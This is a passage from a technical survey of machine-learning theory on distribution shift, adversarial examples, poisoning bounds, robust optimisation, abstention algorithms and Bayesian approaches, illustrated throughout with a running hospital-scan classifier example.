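Suppose, for contradiction, that the set S of inputs more than b away from E holds at least half of the probability. Then at most α(b) of the probability lies more than b away from S. But E has a higher probability than α(b), so some point of E must lie within b of a point of S, which contradicts the definition of S. The region within b of E therefore holds more than half of the probability, and enlarging it by a further distance b′ leaves out at most α(b′) of the probability.

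When an input consists of n independent features and distance is the number of features changed, a result of the mathematician Michel Talagrand implies that the share of inputs more than b changes away from a region of probability r is at most exp(−b²/n)/r. If a model errs on 0.5% of inputs and there are 10,000 features, changing at most 315 of them (about 3%) is enough to turn 99% of inputs into errors. With a million features, it takes about 3,150 changes, or 0.3% of the features.

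Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the same result to poisoning attacks, which alter the training data. They treat the whole training set as one input whose 10,000 features are the scans. Under the i.i.d. assumption the scans are independent, unlike the pixels in an image. Even if only one training set in a million would lead the learning algorithm to a bad model, an attacker who knows the whole set could produce a bad model in 99% of cases by replacing at most 430 scans with other, correctly labelled ones. The independence that makes such training sets rare also ensures that most training sets are close to one.

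In the argument about attacks on inputs, an answer is an error only if it is wrong for the altered input. The formula for L_ε(h) compares the answer with the original input's label. The two definitions of error agree if a small alteration never changes the right answer, as one would expect when it affects only a few pixels on a scan. They differ in the 10,000-feature example, where the classifier always gives the more probable diagnosis for the scan it receives, and so has no error region if that diagnosis counts as the right answer.

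Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, keeps the original label and derives a critical size for the change to each feature:

ε* = σ √( 2 ln(1/err) / p )

Here σ is the noise level within a class, p is the number of features, and err is the ordinary error rate on that class. Beyond ε*, an upper bound on robust accuracy falls rapidly, and at 2ε* robust accuracy is no higher than err. For the 10,000-feature classifier, ε* is 0.055, which fits the collapse in the table. Lowering the ordinary error rate gives little protection because ε* depends on err only through a logarithm. Cutting the error rate from 0.5% to 3 in 10 million raises ε* only from 0.033 to 0.055.

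### Whether images meet the assumptions

Dohmatob's theorem applies only if the classifier makes some errors and the inputs of each class satisfy a condition that leads to concentration. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on a sphere satisfy it, but nobody has shown that natural images do. Dohmatob attacked a network that read 98% of MNIST digits correctly and found that its accuracy fell slowly at first and then collapsed, as the theorem predicts. This is weak evidence, since accuracy might fall this way for other reasons. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) notes that the digits might not satisfy the condition.

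A more direct test is to look for an error region that grows slowly when images are perturbed. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, covered the dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. On CIFAR-10, one such region contained 14.2% of test images and grew to only 29.2% when each pixel could change by 8/255. A leading adversarially trained network of the time misclassified 12.7% of unperturbed images and 53.0% under attacks of that size. On MNIST, the gap under perturbation was much smaller, with 8.3% for the region and 10.7% for the network.

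Concentration therefore cannot explain much of the network's vulnerability on the photographs. A better search could only find regions that grow even more slowly, so concentration would explain even less. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that a later, more accurate method of estimating concentration strengthened this conclusion. However, no one knows whether a learning algorithm could find a classifier whose errors all fall in such a slow-growing region.

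A robust classifier exists under some conditions. If each class occupies its own region and these regions are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can assign everything within ε of a region to that region's class, and no change of size ε will fool it. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove a version of this that allows some overlap. They also prove a partial converse, that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a tiny part of the input space. (They call such a distribution "concentrated", which differs from concentration of measure.) People recognise objects despite small changes to an image, and Pal and colleagues take this as a sign that natural images are concentrated in this sense. Their theorem shows that a robust classifier exists but gives no general method for learning one.

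### Attack compared with shift

The second hospital would have the same mix of scans whichever classifier it installed, so a sample of its diagnosed scans is enough to measure any given model's error rate. An attacker, however, responds to the model, so each of the 1,000 candidate models faces its own distribution of attacked scans. The error rate measured on past attacks does not bound the error rate against an attacker who tries something new. The loan applicants who alter their details to suit a bank's model are an intermediate case, since they respond to the model but are trying to get a loan rather than cause an error.

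But the attacker may not need to see the exact model. Szegedy and colleagues found that digits altered to fool one of their two networks also fooled the other 7% or 20% of the time, depending on which network they had attacked. In the 10,000-feature example, an attacker who knows only the distribution can work out the optimal classifier and how to defeat it.

If the attacker in that example alters every scan, the tumour scans take on the distribution of the healthy ones and vice versa. Since the two classes are equally common, the overall distribution of scans is unchanged, and only the labels have switched. No alarm based on unlabelled scans could detect this extreme concept shift. The total-variation bound doesn't help either, because the distance between the joint distributions of scans and diagnoses with and without the attack is almost 100%.

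Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, sorts attacks by the part of the i.i.d. assumption they break. Most research concerns attackers who take independently drawn inputs and alter each one slightly. The altered inputs can still be independent of one another, but they no longer follow the training distribution, so the "identically distributed" part fails. Adversarial risk fits this kind of attack because it takes the worst case over alterations but still averages over the inputs the attacker starts from.

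An attacker who can choose the starting input may not have to alter it. In Goodfellow's "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake, then keeps resubmitting the input that caused it, so the inputs are no longer independent. The running classifier, with its risk of 0.5%, would make its first mistake after about 200 scans on average, so its error rate over 10,000 submissions would be about 98%. To keep that rate to 5%, the risk would have to be about 1 in 10,000. Adversarial training does not help, because a fixed model repeats its mistakes.

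How much this matters depends on how safely the attacker can fail and try again. In one of Goodfellow's examples, an intruder wears specially patterned glasses to fool a face recognition system at a guarded door, and may be arrested if the attempt fails. In another, someone uploads fake images from anonymous accounts until one gets past a detector, then spreads that image widely. Goodfellow suggests that the eventual defence will be a model that keeps changing after deployment, but acknowledges that nobody can yet verify in advance that its updates will remain reliable.

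## The view that probability is sound and the learner should prepare for the worst case

Each hospital's scans follow a probability distribution, and so do the scans an attacker has altered. People who take this view therefore accept Kolmogorov's axioms. They think the mistake was to assume that future scans would follow the training distribution, and to seek only a low average loss under it. In their view, the learner should specify which changes might occur, choose the model that does best under the worst of them, and abstain on inputs where it has no good basis for an answer.

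Much of the classical proof still holds. The training scans are independent draws from one distribution, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to them. Only the target changes, from the risk under the training distribution to the highest risk across a set of distributions.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation starts with a set 𝒬 of distributions around the training distribution P. The worst-case risk of a model h is the highest risk it has under any member of the set:

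L_𝒬(h) = max E_Q[ loss(h(x), y) ] over all Q in 𝒬

The learner then picks the model with the lowest worst-case risk. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe this as a game in which the learner chooses a model, anticipating that an adversary will shift the distribution to increase the model's risk. If 𝒬 contains only P, the method reduces to minimising ordinary risk.

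One way to define 𝒬 is to limit the density ratio Q(x, y)/P(x, y). If the limit is 30, no event can be more than 30 times as likely under Q as under P. The classifier gets 0.5% of scans wrong at the first hospital, so its error rate can be at most 15% under any distribution in 𝒬. The worst distribution reaches 15% by making the misclassified scans 30 times as likely. The second hospital's distribution is in 𝒬, and the classifier's error rate there is also 15%.

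Other sets limit an f-divergence, which is an average of a function of the density ratio r, instead of the maximum of r. The Pearson divergence is the average of (r − 1)² under P, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of r ln r. To find the robust model, an algorithm alternates between computing the most damaging weights for the current model and changing the model to reduce the weighted loss. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the most damaging weights grow exponentially with the loss.

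Preparing for a large shift weakens the statistical guarantee as much as importance weighting does, because multiplying an error rate by 30 also multiplies its margin of error by 30.

A second way to define 𝒬 uses the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A density-ratio set can include distributions in which rare scans become common, but not ones containing scans that had zero probability in training, since 30 times zero is still zero. It therefore leaves out any hospital with a new make of scanner. A Wasserstein set can include scans that never occurred in training, as long as they are close to scans that did.

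But a Wasserstein set may leave out the second hospital's distribution. Suppose every portable scan differs from every non-portable scan by at least 0.2 in some pixel. To raise the share of portable scans from 1% to 30%, 29% of the probability has to move at least that far, so the average distance is at least 0.29 × 0.2, or about 0.06. A model that is robust to small changes in every image therefore has no guarantee against a change in the mix of scanners, and vice versa.

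### Adversarial risk as a worst-case risk

The infinity-Wasserstein distance is the largest distance, rather than the average, that any part of the probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If scans may move but keep their original diagnosis, then under some technical conditions the worst-case risk over all distributions within an infinity-Wasserstein distance ε of the training distribution equals the adversarial risk L_ε(h).

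Every distribution in the set results from moving each scan by at most ε. The loss at the new position cannot exceed the largest loss within ε of the old one, so the average loss over all scans is at most L_ε(h). Replacing every scan with its worst alteration gives a distribution in the set with risk L_ε(h). The highest risk in the set therefore equals L_ε(h), which is 60.5% for the classifier in the running example. Although the attacker responds to the model, the framework can still treat the attack as a shift to the worst distribution in a fixed set.

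A limit on the average distance instead lets the attacker choose how many scans to alter and by how much. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the average limit is 0.01, the attacker could alter 10% of the scans by 0.1 each or replace 1% of them with entirely different images.

Adversarial training is the usual algorithm for reducing adversarial risk. In the form that Madry and colleagues gave it in 2017, it repeats these steps:

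1. Take a small batch of training scans.
2. For each scan, search for the alteration that raises the loss most. The search moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, as in the fast gradient sign method, but does so many times. After each move it pulls back any pixel that has changed by more than ε.
3. Adjust the model to lower its loss on the altered scans.

Step 2 is the adversary's move and step 3 is the learner's. If the search always found the worst alteration and the adjustments always led to the best model, the procedure would produce the model with the lowest average worst-case loss on the training scans. Theorists call this idealised procedure robust empirical risk minimisation, or robust ERM.

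### The choice of set

A set that is too small gives false reassurance, because the guarantee does not apply to hospitals outside the set. If the set is too large, the worst case cannot help the learner choose between classifiers. For example, if events could become 200 times as likely, the worst-case error rate would be 100% for the classifier in the running example and for every classifier with a higher ordinary error rate.

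Hu and colleagues found another problem, which affects sets of any size. With a density-ratio limit of 30, every classifier's worst-case error rate is 30 times its ordinary error rate, up to a maximum of 100%. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate therefore also has the lowest worst-case error rate, and robust optimisation returns the same classifier as ordinary ERM. As long as worst-case risk stays below 100%, it ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary risk, and Hu and colleagues prove that this also holds for sets that limit an f-divergence. The adversary can increase the weight of each misread scan separately, so only the total probability of a mistake matters, not which scans are misread.

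In practice, learning algorithms replace the zero-one loss with a smoother one that is easier to minimise, but this does not solve the problem. With unlimited data and no restriction on the models, the robust method still leads to the best classifier for the training distribution. With limited data, its solution also solves an ordinary ERM problem with a steeper loss, so the classifier is more sensitive to outliers. The objection is specific to classification, because in regression the loss used in training is usually also the one that matters in use, and a steeper loss can bring real robustness.

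They reply by restricting the adversary further. The user sorts the training data into groups, for example by diagnosis or by the time and place of collection, and the adversary may change only the groups' proportions. Suppose the hospital groups its scans by scanner type and considers a second classifier that errs on 1% of portable scans and 1% of all others.

| What the learner minimises | Running classifier | Second classifier |
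|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error rate | 0.5% | 1% |
| Worst case if any event can become 30 times as likely | 15% | 30% |
| Worst case if only the mix of scanners can change, by the same factor | 15% | 1% |

Only the last objective favours the second classifier, which would be much better at the second hospital. In their experiments, grouping usually lowered the worst-case error over changes in the group proportions, while somewhat reducing ordinary accuracy.

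The user still has to choose the size of the set. For sets that limit the Pearson divergence between group proportions to a moderate value δ, Hu and colleagues derive

worst-case risk = ordinary risk + √δ × (standard deviation of risk across groups)

For the running classifier, the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points. With δ = 0.5, the value used in their experiments, the worst-case error rate is 4.0%. Setting δ to the Pearson divergence between the two hospitals, about 8.5, gives the correct error rate of 15%. A hospital that chose 0.5 would have prepared for less than a third of the actual error rate, and one that did not think to group by scanner might have missed the problem.

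The theorem about f-divergences does not apply to Wasserstein sets, where the adversary moves scans instead of reweighting them. In the example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, ordinary ERM relies on the weak features and fails under attack, while minimising adversarial risk produces a model that relies on the strong one. But here too the user has to choose which perturbations to allow, and *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) objects that the standard theory fixes a single type, which a learner cannot realistically know in advance.

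### Which classes of models can be learned robustly

Adversarial training can work well on the training scans and badly on new ones. This is not a big risk with a list of 1,000 models, because Hoeffding's inequality also applies to the worst-case loss. But neural networks form an infinite class, for which the theory uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the models in the class can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, ERM succeeds with enough data if the VC dimension is finite.

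Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that a finite VC dimension is not enough for robust ERM to work. Applied to the hospital, their construction starts with 30,000 tumour scans so different that no alteration of one is also an alteration of another. Every model in the class labels the unaltered scans correctly, but for 10,000 of them it labels some altered version healthy. There is one such model for each choice of 10,000 scans. No two models mislabel the same altered scan, so the VC dimension of the class is only 1.

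Suppose future scans all come from 20,000 of the 30,000, and one model has no weak spots near any of these. That model is perfectly robust, but the hospital doesn't know which one it is. Its 10,000 training scans include at most 10,000 of the 20,000, so at least 10,000 are among the scans it has not seen, and it can't tell which. Whichever model it picks has 10,000 weak spots, and even if none are near the training scans, on average at least half are near scans among the 20,000. The expected adversarial risk is therefore at least 5,000 out of 20,000, or 25%. By combining such classes for every size of training set, Montasser and colleagues obtain a single class of VC dimension 1 for which no amount of data is enough.

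The problem comes from requiring the learner to output a single model from the class, which theorists call proper learning. An improper learner can output something else, such as a majority vote. At most one of any three models from this class errs on any given altered scan, so a majority vote of three is always right. Montasser and colleagues prove that every class of finite VC dimension has an improper learner that succeeds, whatever alterations are allowed. A finite VC dimension is not necessary. If an attacker can turn any scan into any other, the only sensible models are the two that give every scan the same answer, and a learner can choose between them even if the class contains every possible model. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, later found a different measure that determines exactly which classes can be learned robustly.

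The number of scans required by the 2019 proof might grow exponentially with the VC dimension d. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduced this to a number proportional to d when the class contains a perfectly robust model. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) then proved that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning, even if no model in the class is perfect. Both methods run robust ERM on many random parts of the training data and combine the resulting models by voting.

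In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each part includes each training scan with probability one half. Suppose that a perfectly robust model exists, and that the vote errs on some alteration of a scan that the learner left out. Then at least half of the models trained without that scan err on the alteration, but no model trained with it does. These errors can be used to work out which scans each part left out. A class with a low VC dimension can produce only a limited number of error patterns, too few to work this out for many scans at once. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that if the learner leaves out each scan in turn, the vote fails on at most 60d of them. With d = 10 and 10,000 scans, that is 600 scans, or 6%.

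This result compares the hardest distributions for each kind of learning. On a particular distribution, robust learning can still need much more data than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues cite an example with two overlapping Gaussian clouds, where ordinary learning needs a fixed number of examples but robust learning needs a number that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. The result still holds because ordinary learning needs enough data on its hardest distributions to cover such differences.

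Voting can also take a lot of computation. Montasser proves that for some classes of VC dimension d, any learner that relies on robust ERM has to run it at least 2^(d+1) − 1 times, however many scans it has. For d = 10 that is 2,047 runs, although for linear classifiers a number roughly proportional to d is enough. All these guarantees are also relative to the most robust model in the class, so if that model has an adversarial risk of 50%, the learner may do no better.

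### Abstaining on some inputs

The impossibility theorem of Ben-David, Luu and colleagues shows that a learner that must answer on every input cannot have a useful guarantee for arbitrary new data. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the learner abstain. The learner receives n labelled training scans and n unlabelled test scans. The test scans may come from any distribution, or from an attacker who knows the model and the algorithm, and they need not be close to any training scan. The main assumption is that one rule in the model class gives the right answer on every scan, old or new.

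Their algorithm, Rejectron, has three steps:

1. Run ERM on the training scans to find a model h that makes no mistakes on them.
2. Search the class for another model that agrees with h on every training scan but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test scans as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the test scans, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and use h on everything that is left.

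When the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the remaining test scans. Like h, the true rule makes no mistakes on the training scans, so it is one of the models that step 2 considers. If h were wrong on more than a share ε, the true rule would disagree with h on all the scans h got wrong, and the algorithm would have continued.

The algorithm must also avoid rejecting too many scans. It never rejects a training scan, and it runs for fewer than 1/ε rounds because each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test scans. The rejection rule is therefore fairly simple, and a simple rule that rejects no training scans will probably reject few new scans from the same distribution.

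With probability at least 1 − δ, for every possible test set at once, the share of misread test scans and the share of unaltered scans that the algorithm rejects are each at most

ε = √( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

For d = 10, n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, ε is about 17%. With a million scans of each kind, it is 2%. If an attacker replaced 29% of the 10,000 test scans, the algorithm might reject up to 46% of the total.

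Rejectron also works against Goodfellow's test set attack, in which an attacker keeps resubmitting an input that the model gets wrong. A thousand copies of a misclassified scan may each look normal, but another model that fits the training data and classifies the scan differently will disagree with the original model, h, on every copy. A defence that examined each scan separately would miss this pattern.

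Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a guarantee of this kind cannot improve faster than √(d/n), whereas ordinary learning with a perfect model available achieves roughly d/n. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, recover the faster rate by giving abstention a fixed cost α, where a mistake costs 1. Their algorithm considers every model that fits the training data, computes the loss on the test scans if that model were the true rule, and chooses when to abstain so that the largest of these losses is as small as possible. The expected loss is at most

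α × total-variation distance + (2d/n) · log₂(3n)

Suppose the loss from sending a scan to a radiologist is a tenth of the loss from a mistake. If the distance between the hospitals is 29 points, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is 2.9% + 3.0% = 5.9%. The hospital does not need to know either distribution to achieve this bound.

These guarantees depend heavily on the labelling rule staying fixed. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the attacker gives tumour scans the same distribution as healthy ones. Models that agree on the healthy scans also agree on the altered tumours, so the algorithm has no basis for rejecting them. The guarantees also depend on the existence of a perfect model. If the best model errs at a rate η at both hospitals, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in general no learner can keep mistakes and unnecessary rejections below a level proportional to √η. For η = 0.5%,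 √η is about 7%. They also warn that rejections may fall unevenly on different groups of people, and that collecting more representative data may be better than abstaining.

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extend Rejectron to sequences of decisions, such as driving. The learner has recordings of an expert's actions in one environment. For a second environment, it has recordings of the situations the expert met but not of what the expert did. The learner follows a policy that fits the recorded actions, and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that also fit them would act differently.

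### Testing for a shift before answering

Rejectron relies on ERM, which can take an impractical amount of computation even for simple classes. Testable learning with distribution shift aims for efficient algorithms by letting the learner refuse the whole test set instead of individual scans. As Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, sets out the standard definition, the learner receives labelled training scans and unlabelled test scans, and either rejects or outputs a model. With high probability, it has to meet two conditions:

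- If it outputs a model, the model's error rate on the test distribution is at most λ + opt + ε. Here λ is again the smallest total error, old plus new, and opt is the smallest error on the training distribution alone.
- If the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it does not reject.

A typical algorithm compares averages of the features, and of products of a few features, in the two sets of scans. This is enough when every model in the class lies between two simple polynomials that are close together on average over the training distribution. If the averages match, the polynomials are also close together on the test distribution, so the model's behaviour cannot have changed much. The algorithm can check this without examining the whole class.

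The definition allows the learner to reject any shift, however harmless. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, note that earlier algorithms could reject a test set because of a tiny shift. Their version first removes regions that consist almost entirely of outliers, and accepts shifts with a total-variation distance up to roughly the target error ε. They use the same technique to abstain on individual inputs, and for some classes the running time stays practical as the number of features grows, but only if the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian. The second hospital, at a distance of 29 points, would still be far outside the range that the learner must accept.

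*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to neural networks that predict a number instead of a class. It makes no assumption about the test inputs, but requires the training inputs to be bounded or rarely extreme. It also requires a limit on how extreme the labels can be in both distributions, and proves that some such limit is unavoidable. The running time is polynomial for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units and suitable bounded inputs, but for deeper networks it can grow exponentially as the target error shrinks.

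Stavropoulos addresses a weakness in the error guarantee. If nothing has shifted, λ is twice opt, so the standard bound allows an error rate of 3 × opt + ε. A hospital whose best model has an error rate of 0.5% could end up with 1.5%, which is worse than ordinary learning theory promises. He instead requires the output h to satisfy, for every model f in the class,

(disagreement between h and f on the test scans) ≤ (error of f on the training distribution) + ε

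The learner can check this condition without any diagnoses from the new hospital. Applying the condition to f*, the model that achieves λ, limits the test error of h to λ + ε, because h can be wrong only where f* is wrong or where the two disagree. A learner that meets the condition can also be converted efficiently into an ordinary learner with an error rate close to opt, which the older definition did not guarantee.

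The same conversion shows that the stronger condition is hard to meet. For linear classifiers with d Gaussian features, Stavropoulos proves that a broad family of algorithms needs a running time of at least d raised to a power proportional to 1/ε. Both versions of the guarantee also still contain λ. If doctors at the second hospital define tumours differently but the scans look the same, the learner must accept, and λ may be large with no sign of it in the learner's data.

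## The Bayesian view that one prior can cover possible changes

A hospital that uses a worst-case method lists the distributions it might meet and prepares for the most damaging one. A Bayesian also lists the possibilities, but gives each a probability. These probabilities form the prior, and updating them on the data gives the posterior. On this view, uncertainty about which distribution will hold can also be expressed as probability, so a single probability measure can cover both the shift and the scans.

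### A variable for the environment

Let e stand for the environment in which the hospital will use its classifier. Each value of e has its own distribution of scans and diagnoses, P(x, y | e), and the prior P(e) gives the probability of each value. Together they define

P(e, x, y) = P(e) × P(x, y | e)

An outcome now consists of an environment e, a scan and its diagnosis. The probability measure on these outcomes satisfies Kolmogorov's axioms, and a move to another hospital is an event in this larger space. One value of e could even represent an attacker who alters the scans.

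Suppose the staff think there is an 80% chance that portable scans make up 1% of the total at the next hospital, and a 20% chance that they make up 30%. The classifier's error rate would be 0.5% if the share is 1% and 15% if it is 30%, so its expected error rate is 3.4%. Now suppose the first scan to arrive is portable. This is 30 times as likely if the share is 30%, so by Bayes' rule the odds on that hypothesis rise from 1:4 to 7.5:1. Without needing a diagnosis, the staff can now put its probability at 88% and the expected error rate for the next scan at 13.3%.

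Statisticians use the same construction for regression. In *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025), each environment has its own coefficients, which come from a common distribution that has its own prior. Data from several environments then help show which coefficients stay the same. *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (2026) averages over environments and hidden variables to predict labels in new environments. The method assumes that a new environment changes only how common each hidden state is, not how it produces the inputs and labels. Observational data alone cannot test this assumption directly, but good predictions in environments left out of training are indirect evidence for it.

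The impossibility theorem for learners without new diagnoses still applies when the learner has a prior. In the earlier cut-off example, the new inputs were either all tumours or all healthy. A Bayesian who gives a 90% probability to their all being tumours will label every input a tumour and expect an error rate of 10%, but the actual rate will be either zero or 100%.

### Exchangeability in place of i.i.d.

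A Bayesian who assumes that the data are independent cannot learn from them. If coin tosses were independent under the learner's own probabilities, ten heads in a row would not change the forecast for the eleventh toss. Fortini and Petrone (2024) explain in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that Bayesians instead start by judging that the order of the observations carries no information. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its probability unchanged, so HHT, HTH and THH are equally probable.

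The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed what follows from this judgement. According to *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020), he proved his theorem in 1929 for sequences of zeros and ones, and the modern version covers almost any kind of data. For every infinite exchangeable sequence there is a prior π over distributions F such that

P(X₁ in A₁, …, Xₙ in Aₙ) = ∫ F(A₁) × … × F(Aₙ) dπ(F)

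The sequence therefore has the same probabilities as one produced by picking a distribution F from π and then drawing every observation independently from F. The theorem also shows that the observed frequencies converge, and that π describes the learner's uncertainty about their limit. *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) states that assuming exchangeability is logically equivalent to putting a prior on an unknown distribution.

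The two stages need not describe a physical process. In Fortini and Petrone's example, someone draws balls from an urn with an unknown mix of colours. Nobody picked the mix at random, and π expresses only what the person drawing knows about it. This is one answer to Derr and Williamson's complaint that textbooks never explain what "drawing" from a distribution is. Exchangeability is a claim about someone's information, so it doesn't require that explanation.

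Exchangeability alone does not cover distribution shift. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) points out that, for infinite sequences, it amounts to the i.i.d. assumption with an unknown distribution. If the first hospital's scans come before the second's, the order shows which hospital each scan came from, so it carries information. A weaker condition, partial exchangeability, lets the order matter between hospitals but not within one. If the hospitals are also exchangeable with one another, de Finetti's theorem applies at both levels, so each hospital has its own distribution and a common prior covers all the hospitals. This is the environment construction again.

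But at the upper level, 10,000 scans from one hospital count as a single observation. We can learn a lot about that hospital from them, but they provide almost no evidence of how much hospitals differ, so the estimate of that variation has to come from the prior.

### Two coins with the same forecast

Critics object that a single distribution cannot express ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare someone who knows that a coin is fair with someone who knows nothing about it and considers every bias equally probable. Both give heads a probability of 50%, although the first person's uncertainty is purely aleatoric and the second's is largely epistemic.

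The Bayesian reply is to look past the first toss. A Beta(a, b) prior is a distribution over the coin's unknown chance of heads. After h heads and t tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(a + h) / (a + b + h + t)

Beta(1, 1) makes every bias equally probable, while Beta(1000, 1000) puts nearly all its weight close to a fair coin.

| Prior | Heads on the first toss | Ten heads in the first ten tosses | Heads on the eleventh toss, after ten heads |
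|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 9.1% | 91.7% |
| Beta(1000, 1000) | 50% | 0.1% | 50.2% |

Before the coin is tossed, the priors assign the same probability to heads on the first toss but different probabilities to longer sequences. Each prior is a single distribution, and the difference between knowledge and ignorance appears in the joint probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* calls this reply resilience and accepts that it captures a real distinction. But it objects that resilience cannot justify preferring to bet on the coin known to be fair, since a bet on one toss has the same expected value with either coin. A Bayesian can answer that the preference is a mistake.

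The difference does affect decisions when the player can wait. If the player can watch ten tosses before guessing the eleventh, the chance of a correct guess rises from 50% to 73% with the Beta(1, 1) prior, but only to 50.1% with Beta(1000, 1000). A Bayesian can therefore calculate when more information is worth having, and one of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's main reasons for separating the two kinds of uncertainty is that a learner can often delay a decision or collect more data.

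### Where the prior comes from

Justifying the choice of prior is harder. Even a prior that looks neutral because it spreads probability evenly gives results that depend on the quantity it is spread over. Suppose all we know about a round tumour is that it is between 1 and 3 cm across. Spreading probability evenly over diameters gives a 50% chance that the tumour is under 2 cm across, while spreading it evenly over volumes gives 27%, although both quantities describe the tumour's size.

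Harold Jeffreys devised a rule that removes this dependence by giving the same prior whichever quantity one starts from. For the coin it gives Beta(½, ½), which predicts heads with 95% probability after ten heads. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, mistakenly say that Jeffreys priors change with the parameterisation. They correctly note that some are improper, meaning that their total probability is infinite. They also object that a Bayesian must specify a prior even for a system with no past data, where the choice is arbitrary and can bias learning for a long time. They concede that priors over priors, as in the environment construction, might solve some of these problems, but say that these require a lot of computation.

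Enough tosses of a coin will make the difference between two reasonable priors unimportant. A hospital with data from one site cannot rely on its data to do the same, and it may not even know which possible changes its prior should cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Adam Elga's example of a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say what probability to assign to the next object being toothpaste.

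The choice also determines what kind of guarantee the hospital gets. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) notes that Bayesian conclusions are reliable over repeated samples if the prior used for inference is also the one that generated the true parameters. If the truth is one fixed value, no prior spread over several values can guarantee this reliability. Likewise, the expected error rate of 3.4% is correct on average only if portable scans make up 30% of the total at one new hospital in five.

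### When no model in the prior is true

Statisticians call a model misspecified if it excludes the true distribution. Suppose the staff still consider only shares of 1% and 30%, but the true share of portable scans is 10%. If 100 of the first 1,000 scans are portable, the odds on the 30% share rise by a factor of more than a trillion. The staff become almost certain of that share and predict an error rate of 15%, when the true rate is 5%. With 80 portable scans, they would instead become almost certain of the 1% share and predict an error rate of 0.5% when the true rate is about 4%, and more scans would only make them more confident.

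More generally, under some regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth (*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, 2025). The review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) considers a wrong model of the data somewhat more troublesome than a wrong prior over its parameters, because the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate.

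Bayesians can look for misspecification by simulating data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data. The check would work here, because neither hypothesis would plausibly produce 100 portable scans in 1,000. The staff could then allow any share of portable scans between 0 and 100%. But the check can only find a mismatch in data they already have, and the next hospital may differ in something other than its scanners.

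Another option is to change how the posterior is formed. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes a posterior that stays spread over several models if the mixture predicts better than any one of them. In the scanner example, such a posterior could keep 31% of its weight on the 30% share and the rest on 1%. Its forecasts would then match the true share of 10% and the true error rate of 5%. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory built on sets of distributions, addresses the same problem but departs further from the standard approach.

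### Bayesian neural networks on shifted images

A Bayesian neural network has a prior over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It averages the predictions from many settings of the weights, in proportion to each setting's posterior probability. Researchers expected this to help under distribution shift, because settings that give similar predictions on the training data may give different ones on unfamiliar inputs, and the average would then be suitably uncertain.

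Exact averaging is infeasible for neural networks, so most methods use rough approximations. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues instead used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a very slow sampling method that approximates the posterior closely. The resulting networks performed surprisingly badly under shift. On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian network was more than five percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained one, but on heavily pixelated photographs it was right only 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the conventional network.

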